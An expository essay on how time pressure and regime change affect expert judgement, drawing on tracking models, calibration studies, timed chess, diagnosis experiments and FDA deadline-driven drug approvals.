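# Expert judgement under time pressure and rapid change

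## What can go wrong when experts judge quickly in a changing world

Expert judgement is the opinion that a person with long training or experience gives on a question that measurement can't settle. Doctors use it to diagnose a disease from incomplete symptoms, economists to forecast inflation, and intelligence analysts to assess a foreign weapons programme. Psychologists have argued about its quality since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost all of them. A rival school of researchers later observed firefighters, nurses and naval officers at work and was impressed by their judgement. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to reconcile the two views in their 2009 article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman had spent his career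 on experiments in which intuition fails and Klein on fieldwork in which it succeeds, and they were surprised to agree on most points.

Crises put expert judgement under unusual strain and make it harder to assess. Experts have less time, fewer facts are settled, early reports are often wrong, and events are harder to predict. Suppose that a finance ministry's forecasts are off by one percentage point in a quiet year and by four in a crash. Its economists may have panicked, or they may have reasoned just as well as before about a much harder question. The error could be the same size in either case, so worse results do not by themselves show worse judgement.

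### Verification, scrutiny and tracking

When experts judge quickly, their verification, scrutiny or tracking can suffer. *Verification* means checking that a stated fact is true before relying on it, as when a doctor repeats a surprising blood test before starting treatment. *Scrutiny* means considering alternatives and letting others test the reasoning before accepting a conclusion. For example, a surgeon might ask a colleague to argue that the shadow on a scan is harmless. *Tracking* means revising a view at the right speed as the situation changes. A flood forecaster does this when she raises her estimate of a river's peak in response to rising gauge readings upstream.

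Verification, scrutiny and tracking can each fail while the other two succeed. A team may confirm every fact and still draw the wrong conclusion because nobody proposed another reading of the facts. A view that was well checked and well argued in January may be wrong by March and go uncorrected because nobody went back to it. A deadline will probably weaken verification and scrutiny first, since both take hours before the judgement goes out, while change in the world makes tracking harder.

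Lack of time is only one reason people skip checks, however. Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs ten cents. The right answer is five, and a few seconds of arithmetic would expose the mistake, yet Kahneman and Klein report that about 50% of students at the top American universities and 90% at somewhat less selective ones give the intuitive answer. An expert who made an error in a hurry might therefore have made it even with plenty of time. Checking can also be quick. In Klein's "premortem", a project team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and each member has two minutes to write down why.

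### Unavoidable and avoidable error

*Unavoidable error* is the error that the best possible judge would still make with the same information, and *avoidable error* is any error beyond that. Kahneman's school applies this demanding benchmark when it compares professionals with a model that makes the best possible use of the available information. Klein's school uses a milder test, comparing professionals with the most successful people in their field. A clinician can be more accurate than every novice and still be less accurate than the model.

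In most real cases nobody knows what the best possible judge would have said, but we can calculate it in a simple model. This section uses the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, which psychologists also use as a standard of ideal learning. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* (Piray and Daw, 2021) sets out the filter's equations, and the figures below follow from them by arithmetic.

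Take a hidden quantity, such as the true support for a candidate, that drifts at random from week to week. The variance of the drift per week is q, so a larger q means a faster world. The judge never sees the true figure. She sees one poll a week, which misses the truth by random noise with variance r. Setting r = 1 expresses every error in units of one poll's typical miss. After each poll she moves her estimate a fraction K of the way towards it:

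new estimate = old estimate + K × (poll − old estimate)

With K near 0 she hardly budges. With K = 1 she forgets the past and copies the latest poll.

After each update, a share (1 − K) of her old error survives, along with the same share of the week's drift, and a share K of the new poll's noise comes in. Let V be the variance of her error once it has settled down. Then V = (1 − K)²(V + q) + K², which rearranges to

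V = [K² + (1 − K)²q] / [K(2 − K)]

The K that makes V smallest is K = (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2. At that value V happens to equal K, so the best judge's typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is simply √K. Two worlds and three ways of judging give these typical errors:

| How far the judge moves | Slow world (q = 0.01) | Fast world (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| K ≈ 0.10 | 0.31 (best possible) | 2.14 |
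| K ≈ 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 (best possible) |
| K = 1 (copies each poll) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose a single poll typically misses by 3 points. In the slow world, true support moves by about 0.3 of a point a week. The best judge moves her estimate about a tenth of the way to each new poll (0.095 before rounding), which amounts to averaging over many polls. Her typical error is 0.31 of a poll's miss, or 0.9 of a point. In the fast world, support moves by about 3 points a week, as much as a poll typically misses by. Old polls quickly go out of date, so the best judge moves her estimate 62% of the way to each new poll, and her typical error is 0.79 of a poll's miss, or 2.4 points. Her error is about two and a half times as large in the fast world, and all of the increase is unavoidable because her judgement is perfect in both worlds.

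A judge who learned her habits in the slow world and keeps them in the fast one has a typical error of 2.14, or 6.4 points. She needs about seven weeks to absorb half of any shift in support, and by then support has moved again. This is *underreaction*, changing a view less than the new evidence warrants, and she would be more accurate if she just copied each poll. The opposite mistake is *overreaction*, changing a view more than the evidence warrants. A judge who brings fast-world habits into the slow world reacts to noise in the polls, and her error is 0.67, or 2 points, when 0.9 points was possible.

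An outsider watching the slow-moving judge through the change would see her error rise from 0.31 to 2.14. The change in the world accounts for the rise from 0.31 to 0.79, and her own judgement accounts for the rest. The two parts add up exactly when errors are squared, and the unavoidable part is then 0.62 out of 4.57, or about 14%.

The habit fails because of a *regime change*, a shift in the process that produces events, after which old patterns stop holding. Even the best judge with the same information does not know on the first day that the regime has changed and has to work it out from the polls, so some of the early error is unavoidable. A historian who looks at the whole series years later will tend to blame the judge for missing what nobody could yet see. In the model, the slow judge's typical error builds gradually, reaching 0.95 one week after the world speeds up and about 2.0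 after ten weeks.

Drift and noise are hard to tell apart because both produce surprises. Piray and Daw explain that real change makes successive observations resemble one another, while noise makes them resemble one another less. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, give the example of a slow drive to work. A driver stuck in the queue often cannot tell whether the cause is a broken-down lorry, which is no reason to change tomorrow's route, or new road works, which are. They had 70 people choose repeatedly between two shapes that brought wins and losses, and varied the real change and the noise separately. The participants rightly gave recent outcomes more weight when the underlying values changed faster. Noise had no consistent effect on how fast they learned, and when there was little real change, more noise made them learn faster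 when they should have learned more slowly. They appeared to mistake noise for change. Choosing between shapes in a laboratory is quite different from expert judgement in a crisis, but an expert who made the same mistake would be in the 0.67 cell of the table. The mistake is related to what psychologists call system neglect, which means paying too much attention to the latest signal and too little to the process behind it.

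Time pressure adds noise in the same model, because a hurried judge sees less evidence before she answers. Psychologists also have separate models of how people gather evidence against a time limit, but this is the basic effect. If a deadline leaves room for only a quarter as many independent readings, the noise variance rises from 1 to 4. In the slow world, the unavoidable error then grows from 0.31 to 0.44, and the best K falls from 0.10 to 0.05. In the fast world, the error grows from 0.79 to 1.25, and the best K falls from 0.62 to 0.39. The ideal judge therefore gives new evidence less weight when she is hurried and more weight when the world is changing fast. Whether advice to "react faster" in a crisis is right depends on which effect is larger. Skipping verification makes matters worse, because an unchecked report is in effect far noisier than the judge believes.

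American inflation went through a regime change of this kind, from a fast world to a slow one. In *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, Stock and Watson (2007) describe inflation as a drifting trend plus a temporary disturbance, which is the structure of the tracking model. The variance of the temporary disturbance stayed roughly the same from the mid-1950s on, but the standard deviation of shocks to the trend fell from nearly 1.5 percentage points from the 1970s through 1983 to less than 0.2 after 1990. Their estimates imply that the best K for forecasting the next quarter fell from about 0.75 in the 1970s to about 0.35 in 1984–2004. A forecaster who used the same standard method throughout to predict inflation a year ahead from its own past would have had a typical error of 1.89 points in 1970–1983 and 0.62 in 1984–2004, a drop of about two thirds with no gain in skill.

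Raw error can also mislead in the other direction, as it did in the same episode. Forecasts that also used the unemployment rate had a mean squared error 12% below the standard method's in the first period and 48% above it in the second, although such comparisons have wide margins of error. Over the same time, their typical error fell by more than half. The forecasts therefore improved in raw error but got worse relative to the standard method, and the relative comparison comes closer to measuring what the forecaster contributed.

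### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Unlike the ideal judge in the model, real experts have to learn how their world behaves. When they are short of time, they rely on intuition. Kahneman and Klein, following the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, regard intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation reminds experts of something they know, and that gives them the answer. Speed alone does not make intuition unreliable. The fire commanders whom Klein studied usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if it seemed to work. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could identify infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how.

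Kahneman and Klein argue that expert intuition deserves trust only when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular, meaning that cues a person could identify have stable relationships with the events that follow. The person must also have had a chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, unmistakable feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker is regular because better play reliably improves the odds, even though the better player loses many hands. The price of a single share is not regular in this sense, because if public information could predict it, the price would already reflect that information. Firefighters who enter a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its structure do not meet the second condition, because they have had no opportunity to learn how such a fire behaves.

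Rapid change can break the link between a cue and an outcome, so a former warning sign may now mean nothing. It can also make experts beginners again, because they have seen few cases under the new conditions and don't yet know how those cases turned out. The second problem follows partly from the first because experience can give accurate feedback only if the task itself is predictable, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

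Experts may not notice when their quick judgements are wrong. A skilled intuition feels the same as a lucky guess, and people tend to be confident when their information is consistent, even if it is unreliable. Thin, repetitive evidence therefore makes them overconfident. Such evidence is likely early in a crisis, for instance when several reports all rely on the same source.

Klein stresses that recognising an abnormal situation is itself a mark of expertise. Some physicians, for example, sense that a case fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Kahneman worries more about professionals who are good at one task and become overconfident at another, such as a financial analyst who can judge a firm's commercial prospects and then also judges whether its stock is underpriced. Klein's point is less reassuring for experts in a hurry, since noticing that the old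 patterns have failed helps mainly by prompting slower thinking, which a deadline may not allow.

### Calibration

Confidence is a poor guide to whether any single judgement is right, so researchers test it over many. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. According to *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, the scientists in charge of a set of trials were poorly calibrated. On average, they gave the trials a 72.2% chance of closing on time, but only 13.4% did.

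Good calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. What she lacks is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), takes in both qualities, and lower is better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, calculated it for 1,514 forecasts that a strategic intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011, and split it into its parts:

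0.074 (score) = 0.240 (variance of outcomes) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (miscalibration)

The variance of outcomes depends only on how often the events occurred, which forecasters can't control. A raw score can therefore get worse because the questions became more uncertain. Splitting the score only partly separates the forecaster's skill from the difficulty of the questions, because it accounts for how often events occurred but not for how predictable they were. Weak discrimination may reflect a poor forecaster or an unpredictable period.

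The analysts put 94% of their forecasts on the right side of even odds. Their main fault was underconfidence. When they gave an event a 75% chance, something nearer 90% would have been more accurate. They were most underconfident on the harder and more important questions. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study of 3,622 forecasts, found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main explanation for this accuracy.

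### The trap of famous failures

Such figures do not match the reputation of intelligence services, which comes largely from a few disasters. Disasters have also shaped research on judgement. The study of expert decisions in the field took shape after the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the US Navy set up a research programme on decisions under stress. Kahneman and Klein concede that researchers who study bias generally find errors more interesting than correct performance.

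Choosing cases by how they turned out distorts the conclusions. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, retested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases selected without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed all three times. The same problem can affect studies of hasty judgement. Suppose that 90 out of 100 notorious misjudgements happened under a tight deadline. If 90 out of 100 successes in the same line of work did too, the first figure is no evidence that tight deadlines cause misjudgements. Studying only successes is just as misleading. Kahneman and Klein mention the business books that celebrate leaders who trusted their gut, many of whom were simply lucky.

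Organisations could measure how often quick judgements go wrong by counting every judgement, good and bad, but few do. Mandel and Irwin (2021) observe in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence services do not track the accuracy of their forecasts and so do not know how accurate they are. For some questions, most of the available evidence therefore comes from famous cases, such as the American intelligence estimate of 2002 on Iraq's weapons. That case can show in detail how a check came to fail, but not how often haste leads to error.

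The first cases involve either time pressure or rapid change, but not both. Chess players, doctors, and drug and patent reviewers work under time pressure in a fairly stable world, while economic forecasters keep roughly their usual timetable as the economy shifts. The Iraq estimate and the first year of COVID-19 combine the two. The three cases from artificial intelligence come last because they combine both in a field too young to have long records of who was right.

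## Chess players and doctors under time limits

Researchers can measure how much haste reduces accuracy by giving people the same problem with different amounts of time. A chess position stays the same whether a player has three minutes or ten seconds to study it, and so does a written description of a patient's symptoms. Chess also offers an unusually good benchmark, because computer programs called engines now play far better than any human and can grade every move of a game.

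### The price of a quick answer

Psychologists often describe a timed choice with the *drift-diffusion model*. A person must pick one of two answers, and evidence arrives moment by moment. The running total drifts towards the right answer at an average rate v, while noise of size s knocks it about. The person answers when the total reaches a threshold, which lies at a distance a from the starting point on either side. If the total happens to wander to the wrong threshold first, the answer is an error. Srivastava and Leonard (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks*, give formulas equivalent to these:

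accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as the number inside it grows.

If v and s are both 1 and time is measured in minutes, a threshold of 1 gives a mean time of 46 seconds, and 12% of the answers are wrong. Someone in a hurry settles for less evidence, which means a lower threshold. Halving the threshold to 0.5 cuts the mean time to 14 seconds and raises the error rate to 27%.

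The extra errors do not imply worse judgement. No other rule reaches the same accuracy with less evidence on average, so a person who has only 14 seconds per problem cannot avoid getting 27% wrong. Accepting even more errors may be sensible. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) gives a formula for the threshold that yields the most right answers per hour. If a new problem arrives one minute after each answer, the best threshold is about 0.4, with 31% errors. If the wait is ten minutes, it is about 1.45, with 5% errors. However, maximising right answers per hour puts no penalty on wrong ones, and the harm from a doctor's mistakes usually outweighs the benefit of the time she saved.

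Accuracy also depends on who decides when to stop. Suppose a supervisor interrupts every problem at 46 seconds and takes whichever answer the evidence then favours. The error rate would be 19%, compared with 12% for the person who averages 46 seconds but chooses when to answer. That person stops early when the evidence is clear and keeps going when it is mixed.

Experiments broadly agree with the model. Szalma, Hancock and Quinn (2008), in *A Meta-Analysis Of The Effect Of Time Pressure On Human Performance*, combined 827 effect sizes from 125 references and found that time pressure slightly harmed performance overall. On perceptual and cognitive tasks, it made people faster but less accurate. The overall average combines the gain in speed with the loss in accuracy, so it probably understates the loss. On physical tasks, for which there were few studies, time pressure slowed people down.

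The results varied widely between studies, and time pressure sometimes helps. In *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), participants saw a cue and predicted which of two outcomes would follow. Time pressure improved performance in one of four comparisons, because people chose the more likely outcome more often. It hurt performance in another, and in the other two it changed people's choices without making them better or worse.

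### Working faster, then dropping information

Hurried people stop sooner, as in the model, but they also change how they work. Hong and Levent, in *JDM Under Pressure*, summarise research on these changes by John Payne, James Bettman and their colleagues. People first speed up, spending less time on each piece of information. They also skip some information. Under high pressure, they switch to a simpler rule.

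Suppose a manager has to choose among five job applicants on six criteria. The thorough method is to score each applicant on every criterion, weight the scores by importance and add them up, which takes thirty assessments. If she has time for only ten and takes the applicants one by one, she will run out of time partway through the second applicant. She would do better to compare all five on the two most important criteria. When people chose between gambles under time pressure in an experiment by Payne and colleagues, the thorough method did worse than every simpler rule.

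A simple rule is therefore often the right response to a deadline, but it leaves out evidence. A doctor who considers only the two most informative symptoms will miss a third that points to another disease, and the diagnosis gets less scrutiny. Experts may stop verifying facts even before they cut back on the evidence they consider, since rechecking something they already know tends to seem less urgent than finding out something new.

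Most laboratory evidence on these adaptations comes from students making hypothetical choices, as Maule and Summers (2016) point out in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*. They asked 220 experienced professionals, mostly managers, about a recent decision made under time pressure. The respondents described some of the same adaptations. Some thought the pressure had made their decision worse and others thought it had helped, but nobody checked the decisions against an independent standard.

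### Chess players against the clock

Since the 1980s, psychologists have used chess to test whether strong players rely mainly on recognising patterns, which is quick, or on calculating ahead, which is slow. If they rely mainly on recognition, a time limit should make their play only slightly worse.

Calderwood, Klein and Crandall compared speed chess with normal chess in 1988. Two grandmasters rated the quality of moves by masters and by class B players, who are of ordinary club strength, and the moves seemed only slightly worse in speed chess. But the ratings were subjective, and they did not distinguish the masters from the class B players even in normal play. Ratings that missed such a large difference in skill could easily have missed an effect of time pressure too.

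In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon instead examined the results of matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played four to eight strong opponents at once and so had little time for each move. They considered his performance only slightly below his usual rating. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas doubt that Kasparov would have considered the drop slight. It was about 100 Elo points, enough to take him from first in the world to about tenth. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available game points.

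In 2003, Chabris and Hearst used a chess engine to count top grandmasters' blunders in fast and slow games. The fast games came from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where players had less than 30 seconds per move on average. The slow games were between the same players, at about three minutes per move. A blunder was a move at least 1.5 pawns worse than the engine's choice, where a pawn is the value of the weakest piece. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games, 6.85 in fast games, and 7.63 in fast games played blindfold.

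Chabris and Hearst called the loss substantial. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that the players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5% more blunders, or about two more per 1,000 moves. He argued that the cut should have done far more damage if their skill lay mainly in calculation. The drift-diffusion model supports his argument. If grandmasters avoided blunders by gathering evidence at a constant rate, cutting their time to a sixth would raise the blunder rate from 0.5% to about 19%, but it rose only to 0.7%. The comparison is rough because a chess move is not a choice between two answers, but the gap is so wide that most of the protection against blunders must come in the first seconds.

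Gobet himself notes, however, that counting blunders picks up only gross tactical errors, and that top players may lose more games through small mistakes that add up.

Burns (2004) compared players' overall ratings with their results in three samples of blitz chess tournaments, where each player had five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings, although the players had less than 5% of the normal time. This shows that the same people tend to be good at fast and slow chess, but not that they play fast chess well, because the ranking could stay the same even if every player made three times as many mistakes as usual. Blitz also leaves players some time to calculate, as *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) argues.

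Van Harreveld and colleagues found that differences in skill predicted the result of a game less well as time limits tightened, both among players of many strengths on an online server and in world championship matches. They concluded that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. The evidence as a whole suggests that recognition is enough to find a good move, but that the best players need time to find a better one.

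Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, used much larger online records to measure how much the average move lost compared with the engine's best, in hundredths of a pawn. Players with more than half their time left lost 60, and players with less than 5% left lost 136. Because the two groups faced different positions, the clock may not explain the whole difference. Dziwniel and Lu also trained a program to imitate human moves without any information about the clock, and it lost about 121 on the positions from time trouble. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from the difficulty of the positions, although the program may have picked up some signs of time trouble from the board.

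A second version of the program did receive the clock times. On positions where players had almost no time left, humans blundered 11.6% of the time and the program 11.4%. When Dziwniel and Lu kept the positions the same but gave the program the clock times of an unhurried game, its rate fell to 9.0%, which suggests that hurry caused about a fifth of the blunders. This estimate comes from an imitation of human play, but it holds the position fixed, which an ordinary comparison of fast and slow games cannot do.

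The loss in accuracy may also occur mostly when players have only seconds left. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* describes research in which time pressure had almost no effect on error rates until players had less than ten seconds for a move. The position mattered much more. One additional blunder among five available moves changed the error rate about as much as a difference of 600 Elo points.

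Extra time helps only if more thought would change the answer. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, using two positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times in online games. In one, the move that looks best at a glance is the best. In the other, a deeper search finds a move that raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. Players with more time chose better moves only in the second position, and the benefit soon levelled off. Weaker players gained the most, while strong players already found quite good moves in games that gave them one minute in total. Two positions are a small sample, and the players had chosen their own time limits, so those who preferred fast games may have differed in other ways.

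### Why faster moves can be better moves

In all these comparisons, having less time either did some harm or made no difference. Yet when players choose how long to spend on each move, their quick moves are better than their slow ones. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, analysed 80,359 moves from 1,592 professional games in which each player had at least two hours. They left out each player's first fifteen moves, which professionals often know by heart. The players found the engine's best move 56.5% of the time, and each extra minute of thought was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of finding it.

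Thinking longer did not make the moves worse. Players choose to spend longer on hard positions, and they more often go wrong in hard positions. The drift-diffusion model produces the same pattern if the drift v stands for how easy the problem is:

| Threshold | Easy (v = 2) | Medium (v = 1) | Hard (v = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 29 seconds, 2% errors | 46 seconds, 12% errors | 55 seconds, 27% errors |
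| a = 0.5 | 11 seconds, 12% errors | 14 seconds, 27% errors | 15 seconds, 38% errors |

Each row shows one person with a fixed standard of evidence, whose slower answers are worse. On any one problem, shown in a column, the person who hurries makes more errors. A researcher who pooled the answers in the top row would conclude that speed improves judgement, but anyone who hurried as a result would move to the bottom row and make more errors.

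Sunde and colleagues tried to remove the effect of difficulty by adjusting for how many lines of play the engine had to search, how much better the best move was than the second best, and how much time the player had left. This reduced the penalty for each extra minute from 2.3 points to 1.6. Some penalty likely remained because an engine cannot measure how hard a position is for a particular player. Someone who has seen a similar position moves quickly and well, while someone who has not may think for ten minutes and still play a poor move. Theorists call this tendency for faster decisions to be better speed-accuracy complementarity, and *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) sets out when to expect it.

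Players do not always spend their time where it matters most. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that strong players in a sample of blitz games thought longest when the best two moves differed in value by only about a tenth of a pawn. Choosing the worse of the two would have barely weakened their position.

In the same professional games, an outside time limit harmed play. Players receive extra time at move 40, so they are often short of time during moves 30 to 39. Those moves were 4.3 percentage points less likely to be the best than other moves that took equally long, perhaps because the players were stressed or gave some of their attention to the clock.

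### Doctors

Experiments on diagnosis seem to disagree. ALQahtani and colleagues reported in 2016 that time pressure lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy, but Sherbino and colleagues in 2012 and Norman and colleagues in 2014 found that speed did little harm.

The difference between chosen and imposed speed explains part of the conflict. Sherbino and colleagues measured how long doctors took over their cases and how often they were right. Doctors who set their own pace will tend to finish easy cases quickly, as chess players do, so quick diagnoses can be accurate even if cutting a doctor's time would do harm. The study by Norman and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because they told some doctors to be quick and others to be thorough. But a doctor told to hurry can still slow down for a puzzling case. In the drift-diffusion model, that freedom reduced the error rate from 19% to 12%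 at the same average speed.

ALQahtani and colleagues imposed the time pressure from outside, which is closer to a chess player's rush before move 40. Such pressure can do more harm than the lost seconds alone if the doctor is also worrying about the time. That would help explain why the three results differ, but the difficulty of the cases could matter as much. Another minute will not help a doctor who has never learned the signs of a rare disease, but one whose first idea is plausible but wrong might well drop it after going through the symptoms again. She is in the same situation as the players in Kuperwajs and colleagues' second position. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary both the deadline and the difficulty of the cases with the same doctors.

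All these experiments used written cases that already contained the relevant facts. On a ward, a doctor in a hurry may also ask fewer questions, cut short the examination and skip the repeat test. The experiments measure the effect of having less time to think, but mostly leave out the effect of having less time to gather and check the facts. Haste could therefore harm diagnosis more in a hospital than even ALQahtani and colleagues found.

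### Recognition, and what it misses

Klein best explains how experts can be both fast and good. His *recognition-primed decision model* describes how fire commanders think of a single plan and rehearse it mentally before they act. Since a commander never compares a list of options, he has little use for the extra time he would have without a deadline. The rehearsal also lets him test the plan quickly. Because the fire grows while he thinks, a better plan that comes five minutes later may lead to a worse result.

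Evidence from chess strongly supports this account. Gobet cites the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that world-class players did not consider many more moves than weaker experts but reached the promising ones much sooner. According to de Groot, the world champion Max Euwe understood more of a position after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, an advantage too large for any realistic deadline to cancel.

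The evidence from firefighting is weaker than the evidence from chess. Klein relied heavily on interviews with experts about past decisions, and he had nothing like a chess engine to grade the options they never considered, so a plan that worked may still have been worse than another. The chess results also suggest that the first good idea is often not the best one, even for a world champion. That may hardly matter in a fire, because the commander needs a plan that works, and a slightly better one is useless if it comes too late.

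Recognition is much less reliable in a new situation, as one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition. Chess players never face this difficulty in full, because the rules stay fixed and familiar patterns keep their meaning. In an emergency, a single unfamiliar detail can cause it. Hong and Levent retell one of Klein's cases, in which a woman had jumped from a highway overpass and lay semi-conscious on a metal fence below. The lieutenant in charge imagined attaching a rescue harness from the front, then from the back, and rejected both because she might fall while his crew fastened it. He then thought of using a ladder belt, a strong belt that firefighters wear, and found no fault with the plan. This all took about a minute. As the crew lifted the woman, he realised that the belt was made for bulkier firefighters. She slipped out of it and fell, and a team waiting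 below with a ladder caught her.

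## Drug and patent reviewers close to a deadline

Reviewers at drug agencies and patent offices have far more time than a blitz chess player or a doctor on a busy ward. They apply written standards to long files, and a single decision may take months. They decide so many similar cases that researchers can compare hurried decisions with the rest and check what happened afterwards. Some mistakes become clear years later, when a drug injures patients or a foreign patent office rejects an invention that the American office accepted.

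### Why drug approvals bunch before deadlines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. For two decades before 1992 the FDA had no time limit for its reviews, and critics complained that it took too long to approve good drugs. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies now pay fees that let the FDA employ more reviewers, and in return the FDA works to target dates. The Act gave the FDA six months to review a "priority" drug, meaning one that treats a disease with no satisfactory alternative or that significantly improves on existing treatments. For other drugs it had twelve months at first, and ten after the law changed in 1997.

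No law obliges the FDA to meet these dates, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that the pressure is financial, because the FDA had to review nine out of ten drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees, which pay its staff. A drug that has missed its date can no longer count towards the annual target, so reviewers have a strong reason to finish in the last month before the deadline and much less reason to hurry in the month after.

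The FDA knows immediately when a review is late, but it may take years to discover that an approval was a mistake. Reviewers therefore lack the quick feedback on their approvals that, according to Kahneman and Klein, people need to learn from experience, and they may never learn how much working faster harms their decisions.

Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in month six as in month four. Approvals of standard drugs peaked in month twelve when the deadline was twelve months, and in month ten after it changed to ten. No such peak appeared before 1992. The peak moved with the deadline, so the deadline almost certainly caused it.

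### The dispute over safety

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA officials disputed the finding in the same journal. In 2012 Carpenter and new co-authors studied the question again, using drugs from a longer period.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs that companies submitted between 1993 and 2006. Carpenter and colleagues compared the drugs approved in the last two months before their deadline with all the others. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. The table gives their odds ratios, where 1 would mean no difference between the groups, with 95% margins calculated from their standard errors.

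| Event after approval | Odds ratio for deadline drugs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New boxed warning (the severest kind on a label) | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| A dosage form leaves the market | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 6.92 would mean that about 12% of the drugs approved close to a deadline were withdrawn. But the margin of error is so wide that the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to nearly 40%.

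Michael Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, two of the FDA officials who had objected in 2008, also responded to this study. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they and Schick argue that the data contain several clear errors and that the analysis omits obvious differences between the drugs that could explain the result. When they cleaned the data and added variables for such differences, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

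A few errors could matter a great deal because safety withdrawals are rare. If 6 out of 100 deadline drugs and 2 out of 200 other drugs left the market, the odds ratio would be 6.3. If two of those six were actually approved in a different month and belonged with the other drugs, the ratio would drop to 2.1. For the same reason, the lack of a significant result in the reanalysis is weak evidence that deadlines do no harm. The bunching of approvals is well established, but the odds ratios of 3 and 7 are a poor guide to how much harm it does, if any.

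Some evidence suggests how the harm could arise. The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts to discuss a drug in public. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before such a committee than drugs from years without deadlines. FDA staff also told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines encouraged them to rush the label, which they settle at the end of the review. A rushed label could lead to a new warning later even if the FDA was right to approve the drug.

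### Hard files or hurried reviewers

Hard cases may take longer, as hard moves did for the chess professionals. Reviewers may approve an obviously good drug in month five and argue about a doubtful one until month twelve. The doubtful drug would be more likely to cause problems later, however carefully they reviewed it.

Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching deadline drugs with others that looked similar on paper. They also compared the deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and found the same pattern. Neither step fully removes the problem, since two drugs for the same disease can differ in ways that only their reviewers know about. The comparison group also includes drugs that missed the deadline. These may have been the hardest cases, but their reviewers also had more time and, in some cases, perhaps more data from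 the company.

A date unrelated to the drug's application makes a better test. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied approvals at the end of the year, at the end of each month and before national holidays, when drug agencies have no official reason to hurry. The FDA's reporting year, for example, ends in September.

Approvals still surged in December, which accounted for 15% of American approvals and 21% of those in the other countries that Cohen and colleagues studied, when an even spread would give about 8%. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of the month. They rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before the Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the United States or Europe. The natural explanation is that reviewers like to finish pending reviews before a break.

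Cohen and colleagues then counted reports of harmful side effects in the United States and Europe. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than drugs approved for the same disease in the same year, although the margin of error for the American figure only just includes zero. Drugs approved at the end of a month had about 24% more reports in the United States and 8% more in Europe. Drugs approved in busier Decembers also had more reports per drug.

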